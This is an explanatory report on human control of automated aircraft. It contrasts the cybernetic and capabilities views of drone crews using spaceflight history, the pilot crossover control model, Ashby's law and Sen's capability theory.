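# Human control and human-machine teaming in automated aircraft: the cybernetic and capabilities views

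## The two views and where they come from

Human control of automated aircraft is the problem of how people direct, correct and answer for machines that do some or all of the flying. It arises with airliner autopilots, with remotely piloted aircraft such as the American Predator and Reaper, which crews fly from the ground, and with the uncrewed jets that air forces want to send out beside piloted fighters. Engineers and officers often speak of human-machine teaming, meaning a design in which person and machine coordinate as interdependent partners, each adapting to the other. *The Swarm, the Cloud, and the Importance of Getting There First*, a 2013 paper by US Air Force officers David Blair and Nick Helms, proposes sorting the arguments in this field into a capabilities view, in which machines enlarge what people can decide and do, and a cybernetic view, in which people are working parts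 of a larger system.

Both views can describe the same Predator crew, using the same aircraft and software. A pilot and a sensor operator sit in a ground station, far outside the combat zone, and watch a house. In the cybernetic view, they supply control inputs that produce hours of surveillance, which a headquarters counts and wants more of. In the capabilities view, a commander has given them a mission and the means to carry it out, and they take their aircraft into the fight to look for threats, with the support of mechanics and other staff.

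In the capabilities view, technology exists so that people can fulfil a mission, and machines are "amplifiers of human will". In the cybernetic view, humans matter because somebody has to operate the hardware. They become subsystems of a partly social, partly mechanical system, inside control loops that keep certain quantities, such as the drone crew's hours of video, within set limits.

Blair was an instructor pilot on the Predator, and Helms was a test pilot who had moved from the F-16 fighter to the Reaper. Both took a side in a dispute within the Air Force. The drone force had grown very fast. By their count, Air Force Predators and Reapers had logged almost 1.5 million flight hours and were adding more than 350,000 a year, and in 2011 officials had predicted that drone pilots would outnumber F-16 pilots within two or three years. Whether drone operators deserved to be called pilots had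 been contentious, although an Air Force regulation by then used the term "RPA Pilots". Blair and Helms treat the meaning of "pilot" as changing with the equipment, from the gunfighter in a P-51 to the F-15 pilot with radar and missiles to the F-22 pilot who fights through sensors and data links. They group drone crews with F-22 pilots.

Blair and Helms trace the cybernetic treatment of crews to that same growth. There were too few crews to meet the growing demands, and closer supervision was the safest answer at the time. These makeshift arrangements became procedures and were later written into publications. The video link made the problem worse because a general who can see what the crew sees is tempted to feel that he is there. Blair and Helms call the habit of treating crews as components unintentional. Their history is plausible, but they do not compare how crews performed under the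 two arrangements, and their promise of better performance and more satisfying work rests on experience and argument.

Blair and Helms use the example of John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who beats a steam hammer in a race and dies of the effort. They point out that John Henry has a machine too, his own hammer, although people usually tell the story as man against machine. They contrast his hammer, which amplifies him by turning the force of his muscles into blows, with the steam hammer, which leaves people with less to do. But the steam hammer also amplifies somebody, either the man who runs it or the railway company that can now lay track with fewer workers. Similarly, the video link that reduces a drone crew's discretion increases a general's. Anyone who applies the capabilities view therefore has to say whose capabilities count, and Blair and Helms count the crew's.

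Blair and Helms take their motto from General Elwood Quesada, the first head of the Federal Aviation Administration, who declared in 1959 that the day of the "throttle jockey" was past and that the military pilot was becoming "a manager of complex weapons systems". They read this as a promotion, because the pilot has less direct contact with the controls but commands much more through them. An airline pilot who quotes both Quesada and Blair and Helms in Air Facts Journal warns that a manager of systems easily becomes a man in the service of the machine. By this pilot's account, cockpit automation began as an amplifier, meant to save fuel and make better use of crowded airspace, and drifted toward the cybernetic view once people hoped to automate human error out of the aircraft.

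For Blair and Helms, people who argue about drones as humans against machines have picked the wrong quarrel. Any pilot is already a human and a machine together, and the thing to argue about is how the two cooperate. (Michael Byrnes, another Air Force officer, soon objected that in air combat the human half would be too slow to help.)

They borrowed both names and cite the sources in footnotes. For the capabilities view, they cite *Commodities and Capabilities* by the economist Amartya Sen, who gave the word "capabilities" an exact meaning in his theory of well-being. For the cybernetic view, they cite *Between Human and Machine*, a history of feedback and control engineering by David Mindell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They add that the field of cybernetics is far wider than their use of the word, which refers only to a structural way of looking at people and machines.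 This matters because an engineer can model a pilot as one element in a loop, as control theorists do, without believing that this is the pilot's only purpose.

### Loops, automation and autonomy

Automation means that a machine does a task that a person did or could do. Autonomy is a machine's freedom to choose its own actions within bounds that people have set. An autopilot that holds 10,000 feet automates a task but has almost no autonomy, because it has nothing to choose, while an aircraft that plans its own route around a thunderstorm has some. Blair and Helms dislike the word "drone" because it leads people to assume that an aircraft with nobody on board must run itself. They say the crewed F-22 is a much better "drone" than the Predator when the two are judged by their processors and algorithms.

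Most automation relies on a feedback loop. A sensor measures some quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a target and issues a correction, and the sensor measures again. If an aircraft is forty feet low, the autopilot raises the nose a little and checks the result. Loops can also be nested. A fast loop holds the aircraft's attitude (the way it points), a slower one changes the attitude to hold an altitude or follow a route, and an even slower one, usually run by a person, decides where the aircraft should go. A person can take the controller's place at any of these levels.

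A human is in the loop when the system cannot complete an action until that person does something, such as approving a shot. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while that person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when nobody can step in before the action is over. Pilots also use "out of the loop" more loosely for a colleague who has lost track of what the automation is doing, even if that colleague can still override it.

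### Apollo and Vostok

Blair and Helms support their contrast with one historical comparison. They say the Apollo programme leaned toward the capabilities view and gave its crews real power, which proved essential in bringing Apollo 13 home. They say the Soviet programme leaned toward cybernetics, and their evidence is a claim that ground crews padlocked Yuri Gagarin's controls to prevent unauthorised manual piloting.

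According to the historian Slava Gerovitch's *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program* (2006), the designers of Vostok, the first crewed spacecraft, blocked its manual orientation system with a digital lock that opened with a code. They worried that the first man in orbit might lose his mental balance, and they wanted to keep him from the controls if he did, while still letting him fly manually if he was sane. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had also raised the question of the cosmonaut's mental state days before the launch. After some debate over whether to radio the code up in an emergency, the designers put it on board in a sealed envelope. Two people separately told Gagarin the code before he left.

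With the lock open, he could have done two things by hand: turn the spacecraft to the right attitude and fire the retrorocket that would bring it down. Vostok's panel had 4 switches and 35 indicators. Mercury, the American capsule of the same years, had 56 switches and 76 indicators, and its astronauts could override the automatic system to separate from the booster, activate the rescue system or release a parachute, among other tasks. Yet Mercury was also fully automatic and first flew with nobody aboard. Ponomareva, who had trained as a cosmonaut, holds in *The Human Factor in Space Exploration* (1998) that the two sides began from the same premises about what the person on board was for.

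Gerovitch traces much of Vostok's automation to how one group of engineers won approval for the project. They presented it as a spacecraft that could double as an automatic reconnaissance satellite, so it had to be able to fly itself. They completed the automatic control system first, by early 1960, and then designed a manual one, partly as a backup and partly to reassure the cosmonaut.

Blair and Helms could have found better evidence in the next Soviet spacecraft, Soyuz, whose engineers did describe the crew in cybernetic language. Specialists called the cosmonaut a "living link" in the system and analysed him, like the other links, by delay time and bandwidth. The training manual reserved the most important decisions for Mission Control. But Gerovitch warns against taking this as evidence of a fixed national style. Soviet engineers at first planned to give their lunar crews an unusual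 degree of control, because ground stations could not direct the whole flight and weight limits on the lander left little room for automatic equipment.

The American record also fits poorly with a simple contrast, because the computer flew most of every Apollo landing. Ragsdale (2019), in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*, explains the guidance programs among which the work was divided.

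| Program | Phase | Steering | Throttle | Use in the six landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P63 | Braking, from about 50,000 feet | Computer | Computer | All |
| P64 | Approach, from about 7,300 feet | Computer, toward a target that the commander could move | Computer | All |
| P65 | Automatic touchdown | Computer | Computer | None |
| P66 | Touchdown with manual steering | Commander | Computer | All |
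| P67 | Fully manual touchdown | Commander | Commander | None |

NASA dropped P67 before Apollo 11, after simulations showed that it was too demanding for the pilot. Even P66 was only partly manual. The commander's stick set how fast the autopilot rotated the lander, and when he let go, the autopilot held the new attitude. Each click of a second switch changed the rate of descent by one foot per second, and the computer adjusted the engine to match. In terms of nested loops, the commander had taken over an outer loop while the machine still ran the inner ones.

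Mindell's *Digital Apollo* (2008) starts from the moment when Neil Armstrong switched off the automatic mode on Apollo 11, an act that won praise as a triumph of human over machine. But the computer had already steered for roughly four-fifths of the descent, according to the timings in Floyd Bennett's *Apollo Experience Report* (NASA, 1972). The engine lit 12 minutes and 35 seconds before touchdown, and Armstrong took over the steering by entering P66 at about 410 feet, with 2 minutes and 18 seconds to go. On Apollo 12, the commander had manual control for 1 minute and 50 seconds of a descent that lasted 12 minutes and 26 seconds.

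But those last minutes mattered a great deal. A navigation error had sent Apollo 11 about three nautical miles too far, toward a crater surrounded by boulders, and alarms from the overloaded computer kept Armstrong from studying the view until late in the descent. He landed about 1,100 feet beyond where the automatic descent would have taken the lander. Ragsdale thinks a fully automatic touchdown would probably have ended in a crash.

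So Blair and Helms are broadly right about Apollo, for a reason that has little to do with hours of hand-flying. According to the technical report *Apollo Lunar-Descent Guidance*, the designers gave up some fuel efficiency on the approach path so that the astronauts could see the landing site and choose another. Pete Conrad used that option on Apollo 12, moving the target several times while the computer kept flying toward the latest one. Dust then hid the ground near touchdown, and for later missions NASA added more automation, a mode the commander could choose to use in which the computer would cancel sideways motion while he controlled the descent rate.

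### Three questions in one contrast

The two descriptions of the Predator crew differ over who sets the goals and, to some degree, over who is responsible for the result. They can agree completely on how much the machine does. Blair and Helms do not separate these three questions, but the spaceflight cases show how independently the answers can vary.

How much the machine does, counted in switches, minutes or tasks, is the easiest thing to measure but the least useful for telling which view is in force. A computer flew nearly all of Conrad's descent, and he still chose where to land. The amount of automation matters in itself when there is no override. On Soyuz 1, in 1967, several systems failed, and Vladimir Komarov corrected the spacecraft's attitude by hand, using a method worked out during the flight. Then the automatic parachute release failed. More authority over the mission would not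 have saved him, because he had no manual way to override the release, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

The question of who sets the goals concerns other people at least as often as machines. In October 1969, the automatic approach system on Soyuz 8 failed when its partner, Soyuz 7, was about 1,000 metres away. The cosmonauts asked the ground for permission to try a manual approach, but while they waited the ships drifted to about 3,000 metres apart, too far for a manual approach. They had the controls they needed but not the authority to use them in time. Gerovitch argues that such cases make it somewhat misleading to speak of human versus machine, because the real division of power was between the human on the ground and the human on board. Blair and Helms make a similar complaint about the larger system around a drone crew, which consists in good part of officers. They accept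 the Predator's automatic systems and data links but object to a chain of command that uses those links to direct the sensors from afar, and their remedies concern the crew's authority.

The cybernetic view can therefore also be an accurate description of a system whose fault lies in how it is managed. A crew that depends on satellites, analysts and a headquarters is part of a larger system. Blair and Helms want the crew to be able to draw on that system's resources, which is a claim about how to run the system and cannot be established by describing how its parts are connected.

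The two views cover responsibility for the result least, and it does not reliably fall on whoever does the work or whoever has the authority. On the 1965 Voskhod 2 flight, the automatic system failed and the crew had to orient the spacecraft by hand. Investigators later found that the cabin layout made this impossible from the seats, and that the crew had broken rules. In the final report, they dropped the criticism of the design in exchange for dropping the criticism of the crew.

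In August 1974 the automatic docking system on Soyuz 15 misjudged the distance to the Salyut 3 space station and accelerated the ship when it should have braked, nearly causing a collision. A second automatic attempt led to another dangerous flyby. The cosmonauts proposed docking manually, but ground control refused because too little propellant remained. Engineers later argued that the crew should have recognised the fault at once and switched the system off, while training officials replied that nobody had prepared the crew for that failure. Gerovitch blames the design, which kept the two men as passive monitors and then required them to take over immediately. The Soviet authorities reprimanded both men, and neither flew in space again.

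## The pilot as a part of a control loop

Soviet specialists analysed their cosmonauts in terms of delay times and bandwidths, a way of modelling people that grew out of Second World War gunnery. Someone who aims a gun or steers an aircraft closes a feedback loop, much as an autopilot does. By the early 1940s engineers had a good theory of such loops for machines, but they did not know whether it would work when a person was part of the loop.

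McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, a review for NATO's aerospace research group, quote two British researchers, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, who had considered the problem of modeling a pilot mathematically before the war. They found it almost hopeless, because a pilot who handles one aircraft according to certain rules will change the rules, perhaps without noticing, when he moves to another.

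### From gunners to a design rule

Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in wartime England, studied how gunners aimed a power-driven gun. He hoped to find a roughly linear relation between the error a gunner saw and the movement the gunner made, so that designers could use the same calculations as for automatic aiming. He split the response into a part that a linear rule could predict and a leftover, which he called the remnant. The rule held only under the test conditions, but under those conditions engineers could include a human in their control-loop calculations.

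The mathematician Norbert Wiener, working with the engineer Julian Bigelow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began with the target aircraft. An anti-aircraft shell took many seconds to reach a bomber, so the gun had to point at where the bomber would be. Wiener designed a predictor to estimate this position from the statistics of the aircraft's past motion. He assumed that a pilot under fire, limited by what his aircraft could do, would not fly at random. The predictor never entered service, but it led Wiener to treat the pilot, the gunner and the gun's machinery as instances of the same feedback process. In 1948 he named the study of such processes cybernetics, after the Greek word for steersman.

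In papers published after his death in 1945, the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik described the human operator as a servomechanism that corrects intermittently, about twice a second, and cannot easily change a correction once it has begun. Linear models leave out this discontinuous behaviour, and the disagreement between the two accounts lasted. *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller* (Gaines, 1969) reviewed evidence for both the linear models and the discontinuous behaviour.

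Birmingham and Taylor (1954) turned the description of the operator into advice about what the operator should do. In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, they argued that people respond more precisely and less variably when their tasks are simpler. They concluded that a control system performs best when its designers arrange the machinery so that the human "need act only as a simple amplifier". The operator then only has to make movements in proportion to the error, without working out where the system is heading. They called one way of arranging this "unburdening", in which the equipment takes over mathematical work that the operator would otherwise do in his head.

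Here the "amplifier" is the human, who amplifies an error signal, whereas for Blair and Helms the machine amplifies the human will. Birmingham and Taylor were writing about precision in a tracking task, and they limited their evidence to "short periods of activity". Their evidence does not show that someone who amplifies errors for a whole shift will do it well, or that he will be ready when something else comes up.

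In *The Problem with Pilots* (2018), Timothy Schultz, a historian and former U-2 pilot, explains why the American air arm wanted predictable pilots. *The Man in the Machine* (Schultz and Clark, 2020), an interview about the book, discusses how aircraft came to demand more than pilots' bodies and senses could handle. In 1926 the flight surgeon David Myers and the pilot William Ocker used a spinning chair to study disorientation. They realised that pilots lost control in cloud because any healthy person's sense of balance fails there, not because they lacked skill. Pilots had to learn to distrust their senses and fly by instruments, which some resisted as a crutch.

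By 1937 Henry "Hap" Arnold, who later commanded the Army Air Forces, was angry about needless accidents. In Schultz's paraphrase, he wanted to relegate the human flyer and elevate the mechanical pilot. That year Captain George Holloman took off, let go of the controls and did not touch them again until the aircraft had landed. The Second World War then brought in tens of thousands of inexperienced airmen, and their commanders wanted them to follow checklists and act as predictably as possible. AU Press's review of *The Problem with Pilots* adds that in 1945, the year the Air Staff set up a Pilotless Aircraft Branch, Arnold foresaw bombers without men.

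Blair and Helms claim that airmen have traditionally taken the capabilities view, and they cite Arnold among their authorities. Schultz's history makes that tradition look more mixed. He thinks pilots in some ways became servants of their technology, but that automation also left them freer to think about the mission. Both can be true of the same pilot, since instruments took away some of his discretion but let him fly at night and in cloud.

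### The crossover model

The adaptability that had discouraged Crowley and Skan followed a pattern. In a demonstration that McRuer and Krendel describe, a professional instructor pilot held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger and tried to keep a moving error on a cathode-ray tube at zero. An analogue computer simulated the aircraft, and the experimenters changed how it responded to the stick.

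| What the stick controlled | Comparable task in flight | How the pilot responded to the error | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change | Pitch or roll with a damping system | In proportion to it | 0.14 |
| Rate of change, after a short lag | Roll of a conventional aircraft | With some anticipation | 0.16 |
| Acceleration | Attitude of a spacecraft with its damper off | Mainly to how fast it was changing | 0.43 |
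| Mildly unstable motion | Heading control by rudder | In proportion to it | 0.07 |
| Unstable motion, after a lag | Pitch of an unstable aircraft | With some anticipation | 0.20 |

The pilot changed his behaviour to suit each machine, and in doing so he kept the behaviour of the pair nearly constant. Where the aircraft responded sluggishly, he supplied the anticipation it lacked. McRuer's crossover model describes the combination:

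P(s) × A(s) ≈ ω · e^(−Ts) / s

P(s) stands for the pilot's response to the error and A(s) for the aircraft's response to the pilot. The variable s comes from the Laplace transform, which turns equations about change over time into algebra. Dividing by s accumulates a signal over time, and multiplying by e^(−Ts) delays it by T seconds, where e is the base of natural logarithms. T is the pilot's delay plus any other delay in the loop. The crossover frequency, ω, is in radians per second (a full cycle is 2π radians, or about 6.28).

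The aircraft corrects an error at a rate proportional to the error T seconds earlier, and ω is the constant of proportionality. If ω is 3 radians per second and the aircraft is one degree off, it begins to correct at three degrees per second after the delay. The loop largely removes errors that vary more slowly than the crossover frequency, ω, and does little about those that vary faster. The equation is a good approximation only for frequencies around ω, which is why it is called the crossover model.

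A pilot would like ω to be high, because the loop then follows its target closely. The delay sets the limit. Imagine the error swinging back and forth at the crossover frequency. The accumulation in the loop puts the correction a quarter of a cycle behind, which is π/2 radians or 90 degrees, and the delay puts it a further ωT radians behind. If the total reaches half a cycle, each correction arrives when the error has already reversed, and it pushes the aircraft further the wrong way. Engineers call the remaining distance from that point the phase margin:

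phase margin = π/2 − ωT

If ω = 3 radians per second and T = 0.3 seconds, then ωT is 0.9 radians, or about 52 degrees. The margin is about 38 degrees, so the loop is stable. At the same ω, the loop would reach its limit at a delay of about 0.52 seconds, so an extra quarter of a second is enough to lose control. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give 0.1 to 0.25 seconds as a typical delay for a human pilot, so a T of 0.3 seconds also allows for a small delay in the equipment.

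The same arithmetic supports Birmingham and Taylor. The instructor pilot's delay was three times as long when he controlled acceleration as when he controlled a rate, because he had to judge how fast the error was changing. With the same phase margin, the longer delay allows only a third of the crossover frequency. A designer who adds a damper to the spacecraft, so that the stick controls a rate, gives the pilot most of that speed back. (McRuer and Krendel estimated these delays by eye, by sliding one trace over another, and all five came from one man. They based their fuller models on many more subjects.)

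### A satellite in the loop

If a pilot in Nevada flies an aircraft over Afghanistan through a satellite link that adds one second to the loop, T becomes 1.3 seconds. At ω = 3 radians per second, ωT is then 3.9 radians, far above the limit of 1.57, and the aircraft would oscillate more and more widely. To recover the 38-degree margin, the pilot has to reduce ω to about 0.7 radians per second, which means correcting each error less than a quarter as fast.

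McRuer and Krendel give a rule for the resulting loss of accuracy. For slow inputs, the typical error is proportional to the input's highest frequency divided by ω. If the desired path wanders no faster than one cycle in half a minute, then by this rule the typical error rises from about 4 per cent of the wandering to about 17 per cent. This may be tolerable at 15,000 feet, where a pilot can wait, but it is much harder to accept just above a runway in a gusty crosswind.

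One second is a round number for illustration, but the conclusion does not depend on it. A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 kilometres up. The picture travels from the aircraft to the satellite and down to the pilot, and the command makes the same trip back. At the speed of light the two trips take almost half a second, not counting the time needed to compress the video and process the command. Added to the pilot's 0.3 seconds, this delay already makes a loop at 3 radians per second unstable.

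The Air Force's practice with the Predator and the Reaper was consistent with this limit. A launch-and-recovery crew at an airfield near the operation handled takeoff and landing over a direct radio link with little delay, and a crew in the United States flew the rest of the mission by satellite. Blair and Helms call this arrangement remote split operations. The local crews ran some risk from rockets and mortars, but flying the missions from the United States gave the Air Force many more hours over the target than it could have achieved from forward bases.

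Automation was another way to avoid the delay. The Global Hawk reconnaissance aircraft and the Army's Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator, land automatically, and later Reapers can too. An onboard computer closes the fast loop with almost no delay, while the distant pilot chooses the runway, approves the approach or sends the aircraft around again. The pilot still has control, but in the outer loops instead of the inner ones. The model alone cannot determine how much authority the pilot should have there, because that also depends on how designers divide the work. They often describe this division with a scale of levels from fully manual to fully automatic.

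### What the model explains

The crossover model is most useful for designing aircraft that people can fly well. Test pilots give an aircraft a numerical rating for its handling qualities, meaning how easily and precisely they can make it do what the task requires. McRuer and Krendel connect those ratings to how much anticipation the pilot has to supply. A pilot may hold a difficult aircraft perfectly steady and still rate it poorly, because the effort leaves less capacity to cope with anything unexpected. If engineers count that effort against the aircraft, they have an argument for changing the aircraft instead of blaming or retraining its pilot.

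The model also explains pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's own attempts to steady the aircraft keep it swinging. In April 1992, a YF-22, a prototype of the F-22 fighter, began pitching up and down during a low pass over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The control surfaces could not move as fast as the flight-control system commanded, so the aircraft's response lagged further behind the pilot's stick inputs. His corrections reinforced the motion, and the aircraft struck the runway and burned, but he survived.

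The simple equation would not have predicted that crash in detail. Control surfaces moving at their maximum speed no longer respond in proportion to commands, and McRuer and Krendel fitted the model to practised operators controlling machines whose behaviour stays constant. A pilot whose aircraft's behaviour changes in flight has to find a new rule within seconds. But the equation does describe the mechanism, in which added lag uses up the phase margin, and engineers can look for this in advance. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) analyses an example aircraft in which the total lag reaches half a cycle at 6.17 radians per second, or about one swing per second. Up to that frequency, the pilot can adjust how strongly he responds as needed.

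*Development and Application of a Hybrid Control Theory Model* describes a system that uses the model to continuously estimate a pilot's gain (how strongly the pilot responds to an error) and delay. The reasoning is that changes in these values may indicate a problem between the crew and the flight deck.

In all these uses, someone has already decided what counts as an error. The experimenters, for example, told the instructor pilot to keep the dot at zero. The equation has no term for a pilot who concludes that the runway is unsafe and diverts to another airfield, because diverting changes the target. In McRuer and Krendel's diagram of the pilot and aircraft, the mission is an external input to the pilot, and his motivation appears beside fatigue and training as a variable that may alter his performance. This is a sensible way to study tracking, but it doesn't account for a pilot who chooses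 the goal, abandons the task or decides that the instruments are measuring the wrong thing.

### Ashby's law

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, approached regulation without any reference to delay. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he asked how many different responses a regulator needs if it is to keep a system within acceptable limits. His law of requisite variety holds that only variety in the responses can reduce the variety that disturbances produce in the outcomes. With variety measured in bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities, the law has a simple form:

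variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Suppose that an aircraft may meet eight kinds of trouble, each equally likely and each calling for a different response. That is three bits of disturbance. A regulator with eight suitable responses can bring every case to the same good result. With only two responses, which is one bit, it cannot do better than four different outcomes. (The inequality assumes that, for any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Where one action happens to cure several troubles, a regulator can manage with fewer.)

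A person who can only approve or reject a machine's proposals has two possible responses, and so adds at most one bit of regulation per decision. If all the proposals are bad, the person can reject them but cannot supply a good one, however large the machine's repertoire is. A third button to make the machine search again would raise the limit, as would a way for the person to enter their own plan. More training with the same two buttons would help the person choose between them but would not raise the limit.

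The amount of regulation a pilot supplies, measured in bits, does not show how much it matters. A pilot correcting for gusts may supply far more regulation in a minute than Pete Conrad did with the few clicks that moved his landing site on the Moon, and one refusal to fire can matter more than an hour of accurate tracking. Ashby's law also assumes that someone has chosen which outcomes are acceptable. Given those limits, it can show that a supervisor has too few responses to keep a machine within them.

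### Whether the model demotes the pilot

Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, condemned the kind of arrangement that Blair and Helms call "cybernetic". He wrote *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) partly to protest against organisations that use people as less than responsible human beings. He thought it degrading to chain someone to an oar as a source of power, and almost as degrading to give him a repetitive factory task that needs a tiny fraction of his brain. He warned that flesh-and-blood people can become the "cogs and levers and rods" of an organisation. He criticised armies and companies as well as machinery, so his view is close to Blair and Helms's complaint about headquarters and the drone crew.

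Later cyberneticians addressed the missing goals. In the 1970s the Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems, in which an outside observer stipulates the system's purpose, from a second-order cybernetics that includes the observer. He wanted a theory in which the people inside a system could stipulate their own purposes, and he warned that otherwise somebody else would do it for them. His programme is philosophical and gives no equation for a pilot who changes his mind, but it shows that cybernetics can include a person who sets the goals. Some engineers now use feedback models to work out what meaningful human control of a weapon would require.

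The crossover model describes roughly how a trained person will respond with a given target, display and aircraft. This description is too limited to imply a lesser role for pilots. McRuer and Krendel call the pilot an "active, sophisticated, and knowledgeable system component", insist that he is not an afterthought and say that he is in control "in every sense".

Birmingham and Taylor's advice to let the pilot act as a simple amplifier comes closer to demoting the pilot. Following it during a landing may free the pilot's attention for the decision whether to land at all, which is a gain on the capabilities view. But if a designer applies it to the whole job, the pilot is left only with work that an electronic amplifier could do better. The demotion happens when an organisation treats the part of the work that the model covers as the whole job. This can happen without any mathematics, as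 when a headquarters defines a crew's task as a number of hours of video.

One reasonable objection to this verdict is that models influence what designers notice. Engee, a simulation program, offers the pilot as a ready-made block with settings for gain, crossover frequency and delay, so a designer can calculate the exact effect of the human delay. The block has no setting for the value of a pilot who questions the task. Anyone who decides from the simulation alone will therefore find reasons to take the pilot out of the loop and none to keep him there. Removing the pilot may be right for the inner loops, as it was for landings by satellite, but the simulation provides no evidence about whether a pilot should help choose the mission or target.

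## The aircraft as an extension of its crew

Control theory can describe how well a pilot follows a target, but not how many targets the pilot was free to choose from. The economist Amartya Sen developed a theory of that kind of freedom to study poverty and well-being. Blair and Helms took the word "capabilities" from his *Commodities and Capabilities* but do not use his mathematics. This report applies his formula to drone crews below, which neither they nor Sen did.

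### Sen's formula

Sen judged how well off a person is by what that person is "succeeding in 'doing' or 'being'", a phrase that *Sen on well-being* (2011) quotes from his book. He called these doings and beings functionings. They include eating well enough, moving about and taking part in community life. Economists had usually looked at people's goods and income, or at their satisfaction, which economists call utility. Sen thought both measures missed something. Two people may each own a bicycle, but one who has a disability may not get as far on it. Someone with a disability who is cheerful by nature may be as satisfied as his neighbours, so a measure of satisfaction gives no reason to help him.

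A person's capability is the whole set of functionings that the person could have achieved, including those he or she passed up. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, give the example of somebody who stayed in Poland and did not go to Florida. To judge that person's situation, we need to know whether the trip was possible but unwanted, or whether a lack of money or a refused visa ruled it out. They also set out, term by term, the formula that Sen published in 1985:

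Q(X) = {b : b = f(c(x)), f in F, x in X}

A person's capability, Q(X), is the set of all results b that the person can reach by choosing goods x and a way f of using them.

| Term | Meaning | For a cyclist | For a drone crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | One bundle of goods | A bicycle | An aircraft with its camera, data link and missiles |
| X | All the bundles the person can obtain | A bicycle or a bus pass | The same aircraft, with or without help from intelligence analysts |
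| c(x) | The characteristics of those goods | Speed, range, carrying capacity | A day's endurance, infrared and colour video, a laser for marking targets |
| f | One way of using the characteristics | Riding to work | Following a vehicle |
| F | All the ways of using them that are open to the person | Depends on health, skill and roads | Depends on training, orders and time |
| b | What the person then does or is | Arriving at work quickly | Knowing where the vehicle went |

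The function c is the same for everyone, because a bicycle has the same gears whoever owns it. But F varies from person to person, so two people with the same goods can have very different capabilities.

### Two crews with the same aircraft

Suppose two Predator crews have identical equipment, so X and c are the same for both. The first crew decides where to point its camera, while headquarters makes that decision from minute to minute for the second. Each crew starts by watching a house while a friendly patrol moves along a nearby road.

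| Mission | Crew that directs its camera | Crew whose camera headquarters directs | Headquarters, through the second crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching the house | Open | Open | Open |
| Follow a man who leaves the house | Open | Only on order | Open |
| Search the road ahead of the patrol | Open | Only on order | Open |
| Take a second look at a vehicle that may be harmless | Open | Only on order | Open |
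| Mark a target by laser, once the ground commander clears a strike | Open | Only on order | Open |

A capability set contains what a person is free and able to choose, so it excludes missions that need somebody else's order. The first crew's set contains five missions, while the second crew's contains only one because headquarters decides on the other four.

Both crews may still spend the whole afternoon watching the house and produce the same hours of video, so a headquarters that counts hours cannot tell them apart. Under Sen's theory they differ, as do the person who preferred Poland and the one who could not get a visa. In later work with the economist James Foster, Sen treated choosing as a functioning in its own right, so the same result counts as a different achievement when the person picked it from a larger set of options. This fits Blair and Helms's expectation that crews with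 more authority will find the work more satisfying, but it is not evidence that they will watch the house any better.

The transfer to headquarters can also eliminate options. If the man leaves on a motorcycle and headquarters takes a minute to notice him and give the order, he may be gone, and then nobody can follow him. Similarly, the Soyuz 8 cosmonauts lost their chance to make a manual approach while they waited for permission from the ground.

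The first crew clearly has the larger set here, because it can do everything the second can and more. But headquarters may know from an intercepted phone call that a bomb-maker is two streets away and steer the second crew's camera to him without explaining why. The second crew can then do something the first cannot. Basu and López-Calva point out that when neither set contains the other, it is not obvious which is larger. Somebody has to decide how much each mission is worth, because the formula does not supply those values. Sen represents them with a separate valuation function.

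### An older version of the contrast

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider drew a very similar distinction more than fifty years before Blair and Helms. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he borrowed the phrase "mechanically extended man" from a 1954 paper by J. D. North that the British aircraft maker Boulton Paul issued. The phrase described older systems in which the operator supplied the initiative and the direction, and the machinery extended first the human arm and then the human eye.

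Licklider thought that automation had reversed this in some fields. Engineers had set out to make large computer-centred control systems fully automatic and had fallen short, so people mainly did the jobs that the engineers could not feasibly automate. The people were there "more to help than to be helped", and Licklider suggested that North might call such systems "humanly extended machines".

The two phrases correspond closely to the capabilities view and the cybernetic view. But Licklider added a qualification that Blair and Helms do not make. He observed that any system people build is meant to help somebody, who may be outside the system, and that the reversal appears only when we look at the operator inside it. A drone crew can therefore be the human extension of a machine, while the crew and the machine together extend the reach of a commander a continent away.

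Licklider hoped for a closer partnership than either phrase described, in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work in between. When he recorded his working hours in 1957, he found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. People would also handle very unlikely situations for which the computer had no routine. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", which leaves open who would set them later.

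In 1962, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote a report for the Air Force's research office on what has to change for a person to become more capable. He published a version of it as *Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Mans Intellect* (1963). Engelbart treated a trained person and that person's language, tools and methods as one unit. Improving the tools without changing the methods or training may gain very little. In Sen's terms, new equipment changes x, training and procedures change F, and a crew's capability depends on both.

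### Who steers the camera

Blair and Helms make three proposals for restoring the "command" to the commander of a remotely piloted aircraft:

1. The Air Force should train aircraft commanders to use the full range of intelligence resources and put all the sensors on board under their control.
2. Ground commanders should tell the crew the history of the situation, their intent and their priorities, and stop trying to direct the sensors themselves.
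3. The air command system should respect the prerogatives of these aircraft commanders as it does those of commanders who fly on board.

Ideally, the aircraft commander and the ground commander would plan the operation together, each with authority delegated from above.

All three proposals enlarge the crew's capability set. Access to analysts adds to X, and training adds to F because a crew cannot use a resource it does not know about. The second and third proposals stop other people from removing options from F.

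As a rule of thumb, Blair and Helms consider communication links between commanders of equal rank "almost always beneficial", but say links up and down the chain of command can become harmful unless something protects the initiative of the people doing the fighting. They call a senior officer's feeling of being at the scene addictive and possibly illusory.

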